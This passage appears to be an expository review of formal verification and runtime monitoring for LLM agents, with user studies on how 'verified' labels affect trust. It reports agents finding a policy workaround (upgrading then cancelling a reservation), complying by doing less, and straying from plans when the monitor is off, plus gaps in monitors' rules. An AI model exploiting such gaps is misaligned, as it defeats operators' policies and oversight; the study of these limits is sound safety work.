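3. During the run, a monitor tests each call before the agent makes it, and blocks any call that would break a rule. The plan shows the agent what it can do instead.
4. After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition, which is what the tool promises to deliver. If they don't match, the run stops.
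5. At the end, the monitor checks for unfinished duties, such as reading a file back after writing it.

The warnings in step 2 appear in the agent's prompt, but they would be useful to the user too. An explanation could state, for example, that Dafny proved this plan satisfies 22 of the 24 airline rules and that the monitor will enforce the other two.

Step 4 matters because the proof assumes that every tool behaves as specified. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, that assumption is false and the proof is unreliable, so the system should withdraw any explanation that cites it. Statements about calls the monitor has already checked can stay because they are based on the log.

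SOTERIA also guards against one form of vacuity. For each call, Dafny tries to prove

`facts known at this step and branch condition ⇒ precondition of the call`

If the known facts contradict each other, this holds for any precondition. The system therefore also checks that the facts known at each intermediate step are consistent, and rejects the plan if they aren't.

### What 100% conformance means

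He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks. No run broke a rule with any of the four language models, so conformance was 100% throughout. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed:

| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114) | Toolathlon (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 | 35.1 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 | 45.6 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 56.1 | 9.3 |
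| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 18.6 |

Toolathlon tests agents on long jobs with files, documents and a terminal. The agent broke none of the rules in any run, but it failed to complete the task in more than four runs out of five. An explanation that reports only that the agent followed the rules would be true but would leave out these failures.

Much of the perfect score follows from the design, because the monitor blocks calls that would break the same rules that the experimenters use to measure conformance. While auditing their results, He and colleagues also rightly corrected some mis-encoded rules and added missing ones, which shows that the clause-by-clause check had not caught every mistake. An explanation written before the audit could have cited a faulty rule.

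Each of the 98 rules applies to every call of some kind, so an agent that made no calls would comply with all of them. On Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash seems to have complied partly by doing less. It wrote 281 files without guardrails and 62 with SOTERIA, so the rules about writing files applied far less often. Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With SOTERIA, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the violations matter. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a similar trade-off from an experiment in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

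Proof that a plan obeys the rules is poor evidence that the agent obeyed them, unless a monitor was running or the software forced the agent to follow the plan. On the airline benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed every static check in 65 of 68 planning turns. Yet when the researchers turned the monitor off, a fifth of its runs still broke a rule, because the agent was free to depart from its plan.

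The comparison with other systems is less certain than the conformance result. He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks, with fewer planning attempts. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and the best rival 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Conformance stayed at 100% in all five runs.

### When the formula is weaker than its description

In SOTERIA's published rules, an English description can specify more than its formula checks. One airline rule sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but its formula requires only that the amount equal one or the other. Another rule requires the agent to confirm that the flight was cancelled or delayed, but no rule links the amount to which of these happened. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay and still satisfy the formulas.

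Similarly, a retail rule requires the agent to authenticate the customer before changing an order. Its formula requires only that the agent has already called one of two customer lookups, whatever the lookup returned. A clause-by-clause check would count both policy clauses as covered, so requirement coverage should also record whether each formula expresses the whole clause.

Rules can also miss the purpose of a policy. In one run without guardrails, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because business-class tickets qualify for cancellation. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, though the benchmark's scoring program gave the run full credit. The published rules would not prevent it if the agent made the required lookups first, because they allow the cancellation of business-class reservations and don't restrict the reasons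 for an upgrade.

The table gives the strongest sentence that each check supports, next to one that a writer might be tempted to use instead.

| Check | Strongest true sentence | Tempting but unsupported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The validator passes the contract plan | "Under the office rules and the starting facts, this plan ends with the contract sent." | "Your client will get the contract." |
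| *address* is true before *send* | "An address was on file." | "The contract will go to the right person." |
| The recipient field contains "@" | "The recipient field contained an @ sign." | "The email address is valid." |
| A customer lookup comes before the order change | "The agent looked up a customer first." | "The agent confirmed the customer's identity." |
| The payment fits the compensation formula | "The payment was $50 or $100 per passenger." | "The customer received the correct amount." |
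| Dafny proves the plan | "Every path through this plan obeys the formal rules, if the tools work as described." | "The agent will obey the rules." |
| The monitor finds no violation | "No call in this run broke any of the 24 formal rules." | "The agent followed the airline's policy." |
| The deletion rule passes and the agent deleted nothing | "The agent deleted no files, so the rule never applied." | "The agent deleted files safely." |

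The word "verified" could stand for any sentence in the right-hand column. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents that have produced machine-checked proofs about 239 entry points in 123 software libraries. The specifications for these proofs came from fuzz harnesses, small programs that people write to feed a library random inputs and that may use the library in only one way. Lim and colleagues warn that labelling a whole library "verified" can create false assurance if the theorem covers only a single sequence of calls. In an explanation, "verified" should therefore describe a stated property, not a plan or an agent.

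### Whether proofs are about the world at all

This problem predates language models. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Officials doubted the report, partly because Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Smith, who recounts the incident, argues that a proof of the system's correctness would probably not have prevented the false alarm. The designers had not thought of the moon, so neither the program nor its specification would have included it.

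Smith argues more generally that a correctness proof compares two formal descriptions, the program and the specification. It shows that they are consistent, which Smith would rather call "relative consistency" than correctness. For example, a specification might ask for two numbers *A* and *B* whose product is *C*. Given 14 as *C*, a program could return 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1, the program could return −1 and −14. Each version has a valid proof, but neither does what the programmer wanted.

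According to Smith, simulation has the same limitation because a simulator is also built on a model. Comparing simulated and real trials, as in the robot experiments described earlier, tests the relation between model and world, but only because it includes real trials.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, argues that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, but that a running program is a physical process, and no proof can completely guarantee how it will perform. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published the article, replies that Fetzer misrepresents the goal of verification, which was never to provide an absolute guarantee.

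McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, offers a more useful distinction, using two terms from the philosophy of language. An illocutionary specification covers what a program outputs in response to its inputs, while a perlocutionary specification covers the effect on the world. For a control-tower program, the illocutionary specification might be that it clears a plane to land only after the previous plane has left the runway. The perlocutionary specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots and every plane using the system.

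McCarthy accepts that mathematics alone can't establish the second specification, that the planes will land safely. But someone with a theory of how pilots and planes behave can prove that they will if the theory is true. In this respect, verification is applied mathematics, like the calculations used to design a bridge.

Smith and McCarthy both accept that a proof applies to the world only under certain assumptions, and Smith also thinks proofs are useful, partly because trying to write one often exposes mistakes. They differ mainly over whether it is honest to call the result "correct" or "verified". In an explanation, the system can avoid both words and state the conditions on which a claim depends. "The plan sends a dated, signed contract" is an illocutionary claim, and the record supports it. "Your client's lawyer will receive it" is a perlocutionary claim, which the system can assert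 only if it adds "if the address is current and the mail service delivers it".

### Critics that only report no objection

Kambhampati and colleagues, whose LLM-Modulo design relies on a group of critics, defend partial checks on practical grounds. They observe that in complex planning, such as NASA's mission planning, human and automated critics can at best give "no objection" certificates, meaning that each critic clears the plan from its own perspective and none certifies the whole plan. They argue that carrying out a plan cleared this way is still very different from carrying out one that nobody has examined.

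A good explanation might read: "The signature check and the budget check found no problems. No check covered the deadline." If two sound critics pass the same version of a plan, the plan meets both sets of conditions. But passes from a hundred critics provide no evidence about a requirement that none of them tests. Krentsel and colleagues similarly argue that adding more reviewing agents can't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

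The critics' assumptions also have to be compatible. Suppose one critic clears the Friday deadline assuming the agent will send the signed contract on Thursday, and another clears the signature assuming the only person who can sign returns on Monday. Both checks pass, but no schedule fits both assumptions. Someone can notice the conflict only if each certificate lists its assumptions.

### What listing the assumptions adds

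*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires each claim to name the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. This usually makes the claim narrower. In the email case described earlier, the auditable claim leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover several documents for the same recipient.

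Zhao and colleagues also list what can't be checked even when every record is present. In the email case, a confirmation in the agent's chat interface doesn't count as an approval, and even a proper approval would not show what the person understood when giving it. For the common claim that "the agent follows policy P", they say rules such as "discloses no identifying information" can't be checked, because the fields in a log aren't enough to determine whether the agent followed them.

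Applied to the contract, this method might produce the following explanation:

> Under version 3 of the office rules, this plan ends with the contract sent, and all seven planned checks passed. The contract will have a date and a signature. The address comes from the client database, which the agent read at 10:02 on Monday. The checks did not cover whether the address is the lawyer's, whether the contract will go out before Friday, or whether anyone else will receive a copy.

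This meets Smith's objection as far as an explanation can, because each statement is limited to the rules or to a source. It also shows the user that the next step is to check the address, which takes a few seconds. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test their method.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, makes the list of assumptions part of the proof. The paper separates computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification, from semantic verification, which would show that a diagnosis or legal brief is actually right. It attempts only the computational kind. The proof checker Lean can print every assumption that a proof depends on, and Koomullil sorts these into four groups:

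| Assumption | Example | Whether later work could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's basic axioms | The foundations on which all its proofs rest | No, but these are the trusted core |
| Mathematical placeholders | A standard theorem not yet in usable form in Lean's library | Yes |
| Cryptographic assumptions | Nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint | Yes, according to Koomullil |
| Judgments by models or people | A model correctly decides whether a passage supports a claim | No |

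For each judgment, the paper specifies what evidence the operator should keep, which inputs the judgment covers and how often to retest it. A model that decides whether passages support claims should be retested monthly, and whenever someone replaces the model or the documents. Including these details in an explanation is more useful than a general warning that "AI can make mistakes", because the reader learns which judgment could be wrong and how well it has performed.

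Another part of the system finds the largest set of claims in an answer that it can certify, weighted by importance, and logs the claims it drops. For the contract, it would keep the three supported claims and drop those about the right person and the deadline. An explanation should mark the dropped claims as unchecked, since the user asked about both.

Koomullil's own experiment shows the main weakness of assumption lists. In a simulated file system, the checker tested each of an agent's actions against human-written preconditions. The proofs for these actions needed no assumptions, not even Lean's basic axioms. Yet the checker blocked only 67% of the injected unsafe actions, against a target of 95%. A simple list of forbidden commands blocked 28%. The preconditions were incomplete, so the checker correctly proved that some dangerous actions satisfied them.

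Koomullil acknowledges that a proof without assumptions does not mean that the preconditions are adequate, though a reader who saw "assumptions: none" could easily think it does. Lean can list only what a proof uses, so it can't list a forgotten precondition. The list should therefore always include the assumption that the rules cover everything that matters, which no proof checker will print. People have to judge whether the rules do, and they often discover a gap only when something goes wrong. In the experiment, the logs of successful attacks showed which preconditions to extend, and the checker never blocked a safe action.

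## What users do with explanations backed by checks

Someone who reads "all seven checks passed" may conclude that nothing is wrong. Researchers study how people respond to such explanations by asking them how useful and trustworthy a system seems, or by giving them faulty output and counting the errors they find. Studies of planners with formal checkers have mostly asked for opinions, while most error counts come from studies of agents without formal checkers.

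### VeriPlan: users confirm the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for everyday tasks, and users help write its rules. In one test task, a family counsellor must escort three relatives to another room one at a time, and two of the three possible pairs can't be left alone together.

GPT-4 writes a plan, and a component called the rule translator extracts rules from the same request. It fits each rule to a template, such as "A must happen before B", and writes it in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. It then translates the rule back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and can ask for new versions of the others, and the system uses only the ticked rules.

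Next, the user sets a slider for each rule. At 100%, any violation makes the plan invalid. At lower settings, a plan can break the rule and still count as valid, though the user gets a notice. VeriPlan also tests only a sample of the rules, and those with lower settings are less likely to be tested. If VeriPlan reports no violation of a rule set to 50%, the plan may have obeyed the rule, or the checker may never have tested that rule. An explanation would need to distinguish these two cases.

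Finally, GPT-4 translates the plan for PRISM, a model checker, which tests it against the rules. The user sees a confirmation or a list of broken rules. GPT-4 receives the same result and can make up to three attempts in total. The user can then change the rules or sliders. In the counselling example, the user starts with every rule at 100% and, after several failures, relaxes one so that the counsellor might escort two people together.

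Reading the rules in English won't reveal every mistake. One published example describes a robot that keeps cleaning until it finishes or its battery dies. The formula beside this description has a stray "not", so it requires cleaning only until the job is done or the battery is *not* dead. A robot with a working battery would satisfy the formula without cleaning anything.

### What the VeriPlan study measured

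Twelve people each tried two of three tasks, using the full system and three reduced versions in random order. They rated each version on seven-point scales. The table gives the p-value wherever the full system scored significantly higher. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the versions were equal.

| Full system compared with | Perceived quality of output | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
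|---|---|---|---|
| No sliders | not significant | 0.047 | not significant |
| No rule translator | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| None of the three features | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

Ease of use did not differ significantly. No version removed only the model checker, so the ratings don't measure how much it contributed. The version in the second row kept the checker but didn't let users correct the rules. Five participants gave up on it after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules. One said they couldn't trust the plans without being able to confirm the rules.

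In interviews, seven participants said the list of broken rules showed them what the system had missed and helped them revise their requests. Five said it gave them ideas for alternatives. One learned from the counselling task that the counsellor could bring someone back to the waiting room. Ten wanted the checker to suggest repairs as well, such as loosening a time limit. One participant admitted that they might have accepted a wrong answer without the checker.

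These are good reasons to show people which rules a plan broke. But Lee and colleagues did not measure whether participants found more errors or ended up with better plans. Participants also called the checker a "safety net", which could describe either well-founded confidence or a reason to stop looking for errors.

### U-Define: requirements and preferences

Four of the 12 participants didn't know what a given percentage on the sliders would do. But seven thought some flexibility was necessary for tasks like scheduling, where priorities change, so making every rule strict would not have solved the problem.

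*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sliders with two categories. Users write constraints in their own words and mark each as hard (the plan must never break it) or soft (a preference). "Children must wear flotation devices in the pool" might be hard, and "keep a relaxing pace" soft. A model checker tests the hard constraints and lists any violations. A language model rates the soft ones from one to five stars and gives a written reason. This matches the division between hard and soft critics in LLM-Modulo, except that the user decides which constraints are hard and which are soft. The system produces three plans and lists those with the fewest hard violations first.

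Language models still translate both the plan and the hard constraints before the formal check. On 36 constraints, the translated formulas were 83% similar to formulas written by a researcher. Lee and colleagues call this figure "accuracy", but it is based on how many characters would have to change for the formulas to match, and a missing symbol can reverse a rule while barely affecting the score. One constraint required someone to give the cook a snack during cooking. The translation required only that someone give a snack at some point, so a plan that had someone give the snack after dinner would pass.

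Twelve people tried U-Define with both kinds of constraint, with only one kind, and with neither:

| Both kinds compared with | Ratings | Changes to constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Higher for quality, usefulness and satisfaction | Fewer |
| Hard only | Higher for usefulness and satisfaction | More |
| Soft only | No significant difference | Fewer |

The last row comes closest to isolating the formal check. Adding it did not significantly change what participants thought of the system, but they adjusted their constraints less often, which they said was because they had less to verify by hand. The wait may be another reason, since each formal check took about three minutes in a session of about 15. Participants who had only hard constraints made the fewest changes and attributed this partly to the wait. Nobody scored the final plans, so fewer changes could mean that the plans were better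 or that people settled sooner.

In a second study, six professionals used U-Define for their own work, such as scheduling a bathroom renovation or allocating a grant budget. They relied mainly on hard constraints, but many of these, including a $3,500 budget and a requirement for at least one faculty speaker, didn't fit the checker's logic. Checks failed more often than in the first study, and the professionals rated the system's performance lower. Lee and colleagues propose that the interface label any part of a rule it can't formally verify, but they have not tested this.

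### Whether users can tell a proof from an opinion

U-Define's users regarded the list of broken rules as factual and something they could act on, but five called the soft explanations wordy or "opinion-like", and one of the professionals called them "uninvited opinions". Another participant asked how a plan that had broken hard rules could deserve its five stars.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because people may have been responding to the format. Hard results came as a short list of broken rules, while soft results came as stars with a paragraph of praise or criticism. A language model could also produce a short list of broken rules, and nobody tested whether users would give that list the same credit. The hard results also depended on a language model's translations, which the interface's distinction between hard and soft doesn't show.

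People tolerated mistakes about preferences, but six were more frustrated when the system misread a hard constraint or missed a violation. One called a repeated miss a "deal breaker". Other misses may have gone unnoticed if people check hard constraints less carefully because they expect the system to enforce them.

### How many errors people find

Without a verifier, people accept most plans that look plausible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people plans for six everyday tasks. Three of the plans were flawed. One put two currency trades into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 3% and 21% distrusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it made the good plans slightly worse on average.

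Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested explanations that resembled a validator's report. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. For a faulty plan, the explanation named the action whose precondition failed or the goal that the plan missed. People judged 88% of plans correctly with explanations and 76% without. Their trust in the planner did not differ significantly.

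The explanations also revealed whether the plan was correct, and people read them before deciding. In the other condition, people decided before learning the answer. The gain may therefore come from seeing the answer, and it is more surprising that 12% of judgments were still wrong. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of check marks. Twelve employees of a technology company judged a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. One interface showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The other added a list of the agent's assumptions and a list of requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Each item linked to the relevant part of the log.

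Overall accuracy was 73% with the plain interface (35 of 48 judgments) and 77% with the lists (37 of 48). The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the lists. They found errors faster with the lists, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the lists, compared with 3.6 with the plain interface.

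The researchers added those ticks by hand from the agent's own account, without a formal verifier, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Ticks from a sound verifier would be wrong less often. Still, the result suggests that people don't make up for a misleading tick by checking more carefully, and that listing assumptions beside it may not be enough to change that. The study is too small to settle either point, and it can't separate the effects of the ticks from those of the assumptions.

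Linking to the original evidence had a similar effect. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gave 14 people working copies of the web pages an agent had relied on, with its filters and searches still in place. The average time to reach a correct judgment fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. People caught 68% of wrong answers, up from 61%, or two more out of 28. The difference in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Some people checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

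Research on other automated advice also gives little reason to expect explanations alone to help. In question answering, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Warnings have a mixed record. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people received advice on logic questions and numerical estimates. A standing disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but generally did not help people rely on the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

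### What these results support showing

The VeriPlan interviews give good reason to let users confirm the rules before a check, and both VeriPlan and U-Define support naming each broken rule. Two of the professionals wanted to see the violations first so they could decide whether the plan was worth reading. A combined star rating seems a poor choice because a plan can score five stars while breaking a hard rule. Links to evidence save time, which matters because about 95% of respondents in a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said they verified chatbot answers sometimes but not always.

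If a language model decided that a requirement was met, the display should not show the same green tick it uses for a formal check, because people may become more confident without catching more errors. Listing the unchecked requirements makes an explanation more accurate, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes readers look for what the verifier missed.

### An experiment that would test the label

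No study of plans or agents seems to have compared the same explanation with and without the word "verified", or with and without a list of what the verifier didn't check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few user studies compare different kinds of supporting information. *When Should I Trust This?* also includes a large experiment on factuality indicators, but for chatbot answers rather than plans.

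A direct test would give all participants the same plans and vary only the explanation. Some plans would be correct, some would contain an error that the verifier tests for, and some would contain an error outside its coverage. For the contract, the first kind of error could be a missing signature and the second an address that belongs to the wrong person. Participants would also have the original request and the client's file, so they could find either error.

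| Explanation | Missing signature | Wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Narration | "I prepared the contract and sent it to your client's lawyer." | The same |
| Verified | "Check failed: *signed* was false before *send*." | "Verified: all seven planned checks passed." |
| Verified, with unchecked list | The same failure, plus the list | "Verified: all seven planned checks passed. Not checked: recipient, deadline, copies." |

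The main outcome would be the detection rate *D*, the share of faulty plans in which a participant identifies the actual error. Simply rejecting the plan shouldn't count, because a list of unchecked items might make people reject everything. Rejections of correct plans would reveal that too. For errors outside coverage, the two quantities of interest are:

`harm from the verified explanation = D(narration) − D(verified)`

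`benefit of the list = D(verified with list) − D(verified)`

If the first is positive, the verified explanation makes people miss errors they would otherwise have found. If the second is at least as large, the list offsets that effect. A fourth group could see the verified explanation without the word "verified", to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the facts.

Each plan should have a correct version and a version with each kind of error, and different participants should see different versions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a useful precedent. Its participants all saw the same AI-written plans, some with plausible errors planted in them. But different tasks contained different types of error, so the experiment couldn't compare how often people missed each type.

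The test would also need to be much larger than the studies of agents described above. If people find 55% of the outside errors with narration and 40% with a verified explanation, detecting that difference with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold takes about 170 independent judgments per group of plans with such errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 judgments of wrong answers per interface.
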